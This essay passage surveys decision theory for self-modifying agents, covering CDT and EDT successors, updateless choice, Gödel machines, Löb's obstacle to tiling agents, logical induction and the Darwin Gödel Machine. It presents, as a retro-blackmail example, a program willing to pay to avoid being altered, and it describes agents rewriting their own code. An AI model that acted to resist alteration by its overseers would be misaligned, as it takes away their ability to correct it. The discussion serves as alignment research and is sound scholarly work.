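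If the agent doesn't know on Monday which of these situations it will face, it can write a conditional rule that lets it choose differently in each. The table shows what it can expect from each rule, where q is its credence that the closed box is already full if the examination was on Sunday.

| Rule adopted on Monday | Predictor examines it on Sunday | Predictor examines it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
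| Always take both boxes | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take one box | q × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one box only if the examination came after the rewrite | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The conditional rule is at least as good as the others in both columns, so the agent adopts it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues more generally that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at time t should become one that from then on does whatever would have been best, judged by what it could still cause at t. This successor will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t, and as badly as before in those that began earlier. Forum writers call it "Son-of-CDT".

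### Why the successor is neither CDT nor FDT

If the predictor examines the successor on Tuesday, the successor leaves $1,000 behind on Wednesday, although its choice can't change what is in the closed box. CDT forbids that. The successor doesn't follow FDT either, because an FDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor has modelled its procedure, on whatever day, and the successor takes both if the predictor did the modelling on Sunday. If two successors have the same beliefs and desires, and each faces boxes that a predictor filled on Sunday, the one that rewrote itself on Saturday takes one box and the one that rewrote itself on Monday takes two. Only the date of the rewrite explains the difference, not anything in their present situations.

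The date is only a rough guide to whether the rewrite could affect the forecast. If a predictor works on Tuesday from a copy of Sunday's code, a rewrite on Monday cannot affect the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein use such a copy in a case they call *retro blackmail*. A dishonourable but truthful researcher has a copy of a rich trading program's original code, and can release a virus that will cost the program and the researcher $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident of being paid. Before the researcher decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse payment.

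A CDT program would make this change if the researcher were going to examine the rewritten code, since nobody blackmails a program that will refuse. But the researcher is working out what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. The program treats the original code's behaviour as beyond its influence, even if it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains a copy. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a program that refuses will lose $150 million rather than $100 million. So the program declines the change. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would even pay $49 million to avoid being altered if it were sure that the copy would also decline the change. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Any successor that the program chooses using CDT, once the program exists, has the same weakness.

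Soares and Fallenstein also describe an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. Before the copying, a CDT agent should rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, each player can still rewrite itself to cooperate, but under CDT neither should, because its rewrite won't change the other. The agent wants the same things at both times. Soares and Fallenstein infer that wanting the right things doesn't settle which act is best, since an agent also needs a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In CDT, that way of working things out changes as time passes and the agent can affect less of the world. An agent can stop this change by rewriting itself, but only from that moment on.

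The agent used causal decision theory (CDT) to choose CDT's replacement, much as Neurath's sailors must rely on their ship while rebuilding it. The replacement still treats as fixed whatever CDT treated as fixed at the time of the rewrite.

### Paying not to listen

Evidential decision theorists take one box without any rewriting, but they have a similar difficulty with things they learn before they act. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A woman must bet on every game, at these odds:

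| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox is worth $2 and a bet on the Yankees only $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet will cost her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. Under EDT she should therefore bet on the Red Sox whatever she hears. Over ten bets, she can expect to lose nine and finish $7 down. A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, because it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees every time, so she can expect to finish $7 up.

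Before the announcement, the evidential decision theorist agrees with her. A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. So at the start of the series, the evidential theorist would pay up to $14 to bind herself to the Yankees, or to stop the predictor from giving her free and perfectly accurate information.

Meacham uses "binding" to mean having an extra option that leads straight to wherever a given plan would have led. Rewriting its decision procedure gives an agent this option. Willpower wouldn't help, because using it would mean doing something the agent considers irrational at the time.

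EDT has a successor too, which we can derive from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. Once an evidential decision theorist has seen what is in the boxes, her choice no longer gives her evidence about their contents, so she takes both, and the predictor will usually have left the large one empty. Before looking, she would bind herself to take only the large box. She would do so even if the predictor had finished before she was born, because binding herself is evidence that the predictor foresaw it. Meacham points out that a causal decision theorist would see no benefit in binding herself after the prediction. But if the evidential decision theorist had known the contents from the beginning, she wouldn't bind herself either, so EDT's successor takes earlier predictions into account only if the agent rewrites her procedure before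 learning their results.

The table shows what each agent does on Wednesday if it was free to rewrite itself on Monday.

| Situation | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box, examination on Tuesday | One box | One box | One box |
| Closed box, examination on Sunday | Both | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, examination on Sunday, agent looks on Wednesday | Both | One box | One box |
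| Transparent boxes, examination on Sunday, agent looked before Monday | Both | Both | One box |

### Updateless choice

An agent would never need to rewrite itself if it always chose as it would have bound itself to choose at the outset. This is the idea behind *updateless choice*. An updateless agent compares policies, each of which specifies what to do after every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy with the best expected result, judged before it has observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for what it sees. It still uses its observations, since "carry an umbrella if it is raining" is a policy, but it doesn't rank the policies again after checking the weather.

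In the baseball case, always betting on the Yankees is worth $0.70 a game, and always betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. The example excludes people whose bets would make the predictor's announcements false. The updateless agent bets on the Yankees even after hearing that it will lose. It has no reason to pay to bind itself to that bet, because it will make the bet anyway.

Choosing between policies isn't enough on its own. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent that ranks policies by their causal effects still pays in retro blackmail, because it could never affect the old code. The *updateless decision theory* that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 therefore also has the agent choose its procedure's output wherever that procedure runs, as FDT does. This means it inherits FDT's unsolved problem of how to reason about outputs that the procedure doesn't yield.

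It is also unclear where the outset is. Meacham proposes a related theory, *cohesive decision theory*, in which an agent ranks strategies covering every decision she might ever face by

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here s is a strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : s) is her initial credence in w on the supposition, causal or evidential, that she follows s. If we take "initial" literally, the formula uses the opinions she had as an infant, and there is no obvious reason to defer to those. Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, but philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set. Abram Demski, a researcher who favours updateless theories, considers this dependence on a starting point a real drawback, and asks which mathematical truths the agent should already know at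 that point. CDT and EDT do not have this problem, because an agent can apply them to whatever she believes now.

The other drawback appears when the policy turns out badly. In a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, a person must open one of two boxes, Left or Right. Opening Right costs her $100 and opening Left is free. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in Left if it forecast that she would open Right. She knows from a truthful note left by the predictor that it forecast Right and that the bomb is in Left. Before the forecast, she would have bound herself to open Left unless she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, because that policy saves her $100 and almost never kills her. An updateless agent therefore opens Left and dies. Its defenders reply that she wasn't wrong to make a bet that was overwhelmingly in her favour, even though she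 lost. But unlike a gambler who has already lost her stake, she can still open Right.

### Whether wanting to rewrite is a defect

A causal decision theorist can accept everything so far and keep her theory. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a similar objection to the view that a rational person does whatever is best for herself. In his example, such a person's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver will take her home if she promises to pay him when they arrive, and he can tell whether she means it. If she never does what she expects to be worse for her, she won't pay once she is home. He sees this and leaves her there, so she would have done better with a different disposition.

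Parfit answered by distinguishing acquiring a disposition from acting on it. On the self-interest view, she should make herself disposed to pay if she can, though paying will still be irrational when the time comes. In the same way, CDT is consistent in implying that it is rational to rewrite oneself into a one-boxer on Monday but irrational to take one box on Wednesday.

Parfit (2001) later made this point against Gauthier, who thought that acting on a disposition is rational if having it is in one's interests. Suppose a woman makes herself disposed to ignore threats because people who know this won't threaten her. Then someone threatens her anyway, and ignoring him will clearly be disastrous. Her disposition was worth having, but that seems a poor reason to act on it now. Parfit added that even if she would be better off believing Gauthier's theory, this wouldn't show that it is true.

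If the million is reserved for irrational people, as Lewis held, the agent's rewrite on Monday is a way to qualify for it. Meacham replies that Lewis's explanation shows only that causal decision theory is consistent, because an evidential decision theorist would deny that taking one box is irrational.

Some defenders of standard decision theory blame the agent's limited abilities rather than the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, getting through them all within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but taking infinitely many pieces gets her expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece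 can't change whether she takes infinitely many. She should therefore take each piece, and she ends up at −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she could take the first hundred pieces, for example, and stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that her theory isn't at fault and that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

Meacham generalises this into the *Binding Principle*, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He shows that this principle would help EDT more than CDT. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself does well with the baseball bets and the transparent boxes, but a causal decision theorist still does badly if the predictor finished its work before she was born.

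He then rejects the principle. A person who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision, and doing well in that one is no defence of what she does in the original. It would be a defence if people who cannot bind themselves met disaster under every theory, but cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that the results count against CDT and EDT, and Meacham allows that one of them might still be the best theory overall. His own theory has drawbacks too. Under cohesive decision theory, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking should go, even if she expects to start drinking once she is there.

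Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) go further in *Functional Decision Theory* and treat the need for binding as a sign that a theory gets the problem wrong. They imagine offering a CDT agent two contracts. One commits it to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits it to not smoking in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent will sign the first and refuse the second. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, although causal decision theorists usually treat them as alike. An FDT agent needs no contract, because it can take one box when the time comes.

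A causal decision theorist can explain the difference that the contracts show between the two problems. She can affect the forecast by signing early, but no contract can affect the lesion. By Wednesday she can no longer influence the forecast either, so the two problems are alike when she has to choose. This answers the argument, but she must admit that on Monday she would pay $979,000 to stop herself from doing something rational.

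Whether a wish to rewrite always indicates a defect depends on which situations count. If someone gave a million dollars to every program that chose whichever option came first in the alphabet, any program designed to make money should rewrite itself to choose that way. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example and call such situations unfair because they reward a decision procedure directly. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this is what separates fair problems from unfair ones. In his variant, "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon gives the million to agents it believes are disposed to take two boxes, and he thinks this looks completely analogous to the original. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that Schwarz's demon rewards a disposition and not a choice. But they also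 want to count the version with transparent boxes as fair, and there the predictor may be responding to what an agent would do if it saw a full box, even if it never sees one.

### The rational act and the procedure worth building

Much of this dispute mixes up two questions: which act is rational for an agent facing a choice, and which procedure someone should build into an agent that will face it. CDT, as philosophers usually understand it, is about the first. It can be applied to the second only because building an agent is also an act.

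Suppose two engineers each design a robot on Monday. The robots are examined on Tuesday and face the boxes on Wednesday. One engineer accepts CDT and the other accepts FDT, but both build one-boxers because they want their robots to win the million. Their designs could be identical, even though they disagree about whether the robots will choose rationally on Wednesday. An argument that CDT agents do badly is therefore a reason not to build one, and a causal decision theorist can accept it.

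The engineers may still disagree about some designs. If the predictor finished studying the engineers on Sunday and based its forecast on that study, the engineer who accepts CDT sees no point in building a one-boxer on Monday, while the one who accepts FDT does. The disagreement matters more if they leave the design to the robot. Soares and Fallenstein, writing about AI systems more capable than people, respond to the suggestion that such a system could be trusted to correct its own decision theory. They argue that a system that started with CDT would improve itself only as far as CDT's successor, and that anyone who had kept the original code could still exploit it.

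Demski objects to separating the two questions so neatly. He thinks of an agent as a large collection of decisions that serve shared purposes, much as an animal's organs do. On this view, advice that makes Monday's decision undermine Wednesday's is bad advice to the agent, even if each piece looks sensible alone. He also thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to be in it. We would then judge a procedure by its average result over everything that could have happened, and the bomb case would barely affect that average.

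This is a good reason to want Monday and Wednesday to agree, but it doesn't determine which of them should give way. Demski himself allows that an agent may care about what happens in the actual world but not in worlds that might have been. Such an agent can change its plans after learning which world is actual without being in conflict with itself. He describes this part of his view as unfinished.

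The separation also leaves open how strongly a theory's failure to recommend its own use counts against what it implies about acts. Moral philosophers have faced a similar question about utilitarianism. If people who constantly calculate what would produce the most happiness end up producing less of it, utilitarians should calculate less, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. The parallel is imperfect because a utilitarian who calculates less hopes to perform more of the acts her theory counts as right, whereas the CDT agent rewrites itself in order to perform an act its theory counts as wrong.

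When the boxes are transparent, every decision theory has a drawback. An agent that sees $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other will either take both or leave the $1,000. If it takes both, it does something that it would have paid, before looking, to keep itself from doing. If it leaves the $1,000, it gives up money that it can see and could take. MacAskill and many other philosophers object more to an act that is certain to leave one worse off, while Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski object more to following a theory that one would pay to escape.

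## Can an agent trust the procedure it is about to adopt?

An agent that turns itself into a one-boxer on Monday knows exactly what its successor will do on Wednesday. Usually an agent can't know this, especially if it rewrites itself to reason better. If it could already work out everything the better reasoner would conclude, it would have little to gain from the change. Such an agent has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet.

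One strict answer is that an agent should trust a new procedure only if it has a proof that the procedure is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary program for solving problems and another program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which takes into account the cost of computing time. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem*:

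u(switch to the new program now) > u(leave the code as it is and keep searching)

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may overwrite all of the old code, including the proof searcher. For example, the machine might find a way to double the speed of part of the searcher. It doesn't have to calculate the utility of switching or of not switching, as long as it can prove that the time saved will be worth more than the time the change takes.

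Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* shows that, in one sense, a machine can accept the first improvement it finds without missing a better one. If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still use whatever its searcher finds later, so a proof that switching is worth more than waiting must already include the value of those later finds. The proof also covers the rewrite's effects on all further rewrites, so the machine needs no separate procedure for judging how it judges rewrites.

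The theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency doesn't seem to be enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If they overstate the speed of the machine's memory, for example, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will improve. The machine must ignore every rewrite whose value it can't prove from its axioms in the time it has, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite is useful.

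The target theorem also has a way of choosing built into it. The machine compares its two options by supposing that only the bit that triggers the switch differs, with the rest of its state and the environment at that moment held fixed, much as a causal decision theorist would. If a predictor had already filled the boxes, the machine would presumably calculate no benefit from becoming a one-boxer. The proof shows that a rewrite meets the machine's current standard without testing whether that standard is a good one.

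### Löb's theorem

If the replacement is another program that acts only on proofs, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will be safe without having seen them. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this surprisingly difficult.

Let T be any theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "P is provable in T". The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

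If T proves □P → P, meaning that P is true provided that P is provable in T, then T already proves P. So a consistent T can't prove □P → P for every P, even though this seems to express only that T is reliable. If P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931.

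The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence. If T proves □P → P, the following reasoning can take place inside T:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable.
3. Together, these make P provable. So if L is provable, P is provable.
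4. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then P.
5. But that is L, and T has now proved it. So L is provable, and P follows.

### Where the agent's argument fails

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves. They called these *tiling* agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles.

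Suppose an agent performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act is safe. It is considering a successor that will follow the same rule and use the same T. It doesn't know which acts the successor will choose, so it has to argue in general terms:

1. If the successor performs an act, T proves that the act is safe.
2. If T proves that an act is safe, the act is safe.
3. So if the successor performs an act, the act is safe.

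The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. The argument fails at step 2, the claim that if T proves an act is safe, then it is safe (□P → P, where P is "this act is safe"). By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for an act only if it can prove that the act is safe. To prove step 2 for every act the successor might consider, T would have to prove that all of them are safe, including the disastrous ones.

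*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the same result for expected utility. The agent in the paper has a default act and departs from it only if it can prove that some alternative is at least as good. If the agent could prove step 2 for a successor like itself, it could also prove that every possible act is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst thing the successor could do. Fallenstein and Soares consider a Gödel machine to be essentially such an agent, whose default is to keep choosing by proof, and they argue that this makes its target theorems very difficult to prove.

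The agent's designers can use the three-step argument because they believe that the theorems of T are true, and they don't have to derive this belief from T. People who trust T therefore have a good reason to approve the successor, but the agent can't use that reason because it accepts only what T proves. This case seems to contradict Schmidhuber, who wrote that the limits of proof shouldn't worry us because people can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.

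The obstacle arises only in some cases. An agent doesn't need step 2 if it can check each of its successor's acts in advance, and it can prove step 2 if the successor uses a weaker theory than its own.

An obvious remedy, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is for each successor to use a weaker theory than the agent that approves it. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

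Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than the one before it, although an agent usually rewrites itself to reason better. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent could use up its supply of theories without improving itself.

### The procrastination paradox

Logicians can write down a theory that assumes its own proofs are reliable, but the theory is inconsistent, so an agent cannot simply make this assumption about its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares show that the assumption can cause problems even apart from the formal contradiction.

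An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it may wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

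An agent that relies on ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't prove that its later arguments will be sound, so it presses the button. The limitation that stops an agent from approving good successors also stops it from putting things off forever, and a remedy for the first problem has to avoid bringing back the second. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that reasons with probabilities to get around Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

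Fallenstein and Soares consider another construction more promising: an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only true statements and can prove that theorems of a certain kind in the next theory are true. By Gödel's theorem, no theory in the sequence can prove the one before it consistent, so each is weaker than its predecessor in that sense. But the sequence has no last member, so an agent can approve one rewrite after another indefinitely.

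The theorem must be a claim that something holds at every step, where a computer could check any single step. "At every time, the system has not yet destroyed the world" qualifies if the environment is computable. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not, because no finite number of checks could show it to be false. The agent can still compare acts by expected utility if it discounts the future heavily enough for the total to be finite. It can then express the comparison as a claim about every finite cut-off, counting everything after the cut-off as generously as possible. But an agent that discounts the future this way cares when the button is pressed, so it no longer has the original temptation to wait.

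### Trusting one's later credences

A person who relies on her future self expects that if she becomes confident of something after more thought, it is probably true, even though she seldom has a proof that she will be right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a mathematical version of this attitude.

A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including ones that nobody has proved or refuted, and revises them as it thinks for longer and a separate process proves more theorems. We can treat its probabilities as prices for bets. The requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Much else follows from this requirement, including a form of self-trust:

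P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≳ 0.95

Here φ is a mathematical claim, P_now and P_later are the inductor's present and later credences, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run". Suppose φ is the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7. The inductor's credence in φ may be 10% today. But its credence today given that it will later be more than 95% confident in φ is about 95% or higher.

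An inductor can't trust its later credences completely, because some sentences are about those credences. Let φ be the claim "my later credence in φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, it should be nearly certain now that φ is false, since 0.5 is not below 0.5, and it shouldn't adopt the later credence. If it supposes only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell whether that credence will be below 0.5, and a present credence of about 0.5 is reasonable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, therefore states self-trust in terms of later credences that the inductor knows only to limited precision.

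This improves on the agent that needs proofs, but it covers less than an agent needs when it is about to rewrite itself. The guarantee holds in the long run, but doesn't specify how long that is. It also concerns the same inductor after more thought, so an agent that plans to replace its method of forming credences can't rely on it directly. Finally, it covers beliefs but not choices, and two agents could agree on how likely the closed box is to be full and still disagree about whether to take both boxes.

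In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, which is supposed to give agents no reason to rewrite themselves, and prove this for a version in which the agent picks a complete policy at the outset. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good. For every policy that involves rewriting, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

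The three authors find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every choice in one calculation doesn't have to trust any later reasoning. A more realistic agent chooses its response to each situation separately, while unsure how it will respond in others. But then it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds confident that it presses red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected payoff on this one, so it may press red both times and get only $5.

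Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Under this assumption, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. They admit that the agent's self-trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the quality of its decisions, not from how it decides. They then look for weaker assumptions for agents whose rewrites can change only one response at a time. They present all their results as sketches.

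### A checker that stays the same

Proofs are easier to use when the program that checks them stays fixed. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below works. A person or a language model can propose a change to a level, but must include a proof that the change meets a stated requirement. A small program checks the proof and accepts or rejects the change.

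In Amin's main example, everything that worked before a change must still give the same result after it. The programming language has expressions such as (+ 1 2), in which the first item is an operation to perform on the others. The checker accepted a change that lets a number come first and multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

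Even the requirements can change, as long as the change passes the check one level up. The proof checker stays the same, and people have to trust it on independent grounds. They no longer need the system to prove that its proofs are reliable. But a requirement to preserve existing results also prevents the system from correcting them. A two-boxer with this requirement could learn to handle new problems but could never become a one-boxer.

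### Testing instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up proof. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, an extra tool for running tests might help a program that uses one language model but hinder one that uses another. So they let their system make changes and measured the results.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement to its own code and makes the change. The new version attempts the tasks, and it joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in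 the archive, so a version with a poor score can still be the ancestor of a good one.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added better tools for editing files, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and another in which each new agent had to build on the latest one. Both did worse. The first comparison is more relevant here because it suggests that the agents became better at improving agents as well as at the tasks.

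The agents could change their tools and how they approached a task, but the language model, the rules for keeping agents and picking parents, and the tasks that determined their scores stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable because self-modification is a programming task, but the scores don't measure how a new version will behave in situations unlike the scored tasks.

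The archive gives this system an advantage that Neurath's sailors lack. A bad change ruins only one copy, and the earlier versions remain to build on. Testing therefore suits a procedure whose mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. It helps much less when an agent will face a choice only once, or when people disagree about what counts as doing well. In a thousand trials of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers would leave with more money, but two-boxers already accept this, so the result would not settle the dispute.

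Other systems differ in what they keep fixed. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This drops the assumption that an agent's own score is a good enough guide to its value as a parent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications. If they improve that procedure, they do so by some measure of improvement, and one can still ask whether to trust that measure.

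### Keeping every level open to correction

Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, proposes leaving every level of an agent's reasoning open to revision. What a person should do depends on her goals and beliefs, but she can be unsure about those, about how to turn them into decisions, and about how to handle that uncertainty. Designers of AI systems usually exempt some level from revision. For instance, they might define people's values as whatever people say they want, and have the system treat that definition as final. Demski would let people point out flaws in the definition, in how the system reasons about those flaws, and so on, and have the system apply what it learns at one level to the others. The system would also have revisable beliefs about what makes a revision legitimate.

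One objection to a framework that covers every level is that it would be just another level, with its own problems. Demski answers with an analogy to infinite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, but ω + 1 comes after ω. The cardinal ℵ₀, which measures how many finite numbers there are, doesn't get larger if we add one. Demski wants a framework like ℵ₀, one that also oversees itself. The analogy clarifies what he wants but doesn't show that such a framework is possible.

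A commenter on the essay compared people to Neurath's ship, since they can hold some of their values and beliefs fixed while modifying others, and preferred this circular picture to an endless series of levels. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks it gives too little guidance, because it offers no way to improve the ship except to let the repairs continue, and they may make it worse. If we instead think of each level as a set of views about how to readjust the level below, we can ask which repairs are good. He adds that philosophers who justify beliefs by how well they fit together usually treat their definition of fitting together as fixed.

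Another commenter, Bunthut, objected that Demski's proposal still needs a formal system with its own assumptions, so there is something an agent following it can't revise. If the agent could revise anything, only physical limits would constrain it, not any principle of rationality.

Demski's reply compares a programmable computer with a lump of matter. The computer's programs can't change its rigid structure, but that structure hardly restricts what they can do. Even designers of flexible programming languages rarely complain that the hardware is fixed. He contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. It can learn almost any pattern, but it can't learn that it should weigh the programs by something other than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating credences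 on evidence. Demski wants a fixed underlying system that could still learn any particular way of choosing between hypotheses.

The reply grants Bunthut's main point but argues that it does little harm. However, a fixed part that assumes very little also guarantees very little. A computer will run a program whether the program improves its own standards or ruins them. If the Gödel machine's axioms are true, it can rule out bad rewrites, but only because it tests every change against those axioms. For the same reason, it can't approve a successor whose merits it can't prove from them. Demski's fixed part has to assume enough to distinguish changes that improve the system's standards from changes that corrupt them, and the more it assumes, the more it matters that it can't be corrected from within the system.

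## How should one act when unsure which decision theory is right?

A person who doubts her way of choosing may have to act before she has finished revising it. Suppose that, after reading the arguments about Newcomb's problem, she is 90% confident in causal decision theory (CDT) and 10% confident in evidential decision theory (EDT). If she simply follows the theory she finds more likely, she will take both boxes whether the open box holds $1 or $900,000, but it seems that the amount should matter to someone in her position.

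### Nozick's weights and MacAskill's credences

Robert Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He noticed that people's judgements change with the amounts in the boxes, and proposed ranking acts by their *decision value*:

DV(A) = W₁ · CEV(A) + W₂ · EEV(A)

Here CEV(A) and EEV(A) are the act's causal and evidential expected values, and W₁ and W₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are one half and the predictor is again right 99% of the time. If the open box holds $1, one-boxing is $979,999 better evidentially and $1 worse causally, so it has the higher decision value. If the open box holds $900,000, one-boxing is $80,000 better evidentially and $900,000 worse causally, so two-boxing has the higher decision value.

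Nozick called the weights "measures of the legitimate force of each principle" (quoted in MacAskill 2014, *Normative Uncertainty*). He didn't mean them as credences, though it would be natural to read them as such. He thought neither theory was wholly adequate alone, so a person should use both even if she had no doubts left to hedge against.

MacAskill kept the sum but used credences as the weights. In his *meta decision theory*, which he set out in this thesis and in a 2016 article, a person who is unsure which decision theory is correct should choose the act with the highest *meta expected value*:

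MEV(A) = C(D₁) · V₁(A) + C(D₂) · V₂(A) + … + C(Dₙ) · Vₙ(A)

C(Dᵢ) is her credence in the decision theory Dᵢ, and Vᵢ(A) is the value of the act under that theory. (One could also make the credences conditional on the act, but this almost never changes the result.)

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT and $1,000 less under CDT. If a dollar counts the same under both theories and an agent divides all her credence between them, a credence of p in EDT favours one-boxing when p × 979,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000, which is true for any p above 1 in 980. If the open box holds x dollars, the threshold is x divided by 980,000.

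| Money in the open box | At stake under EDT | At stake under CDT | Credence in EDT above which she should one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | 10.2% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 91.8% |
| $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 | No credence is high enough |

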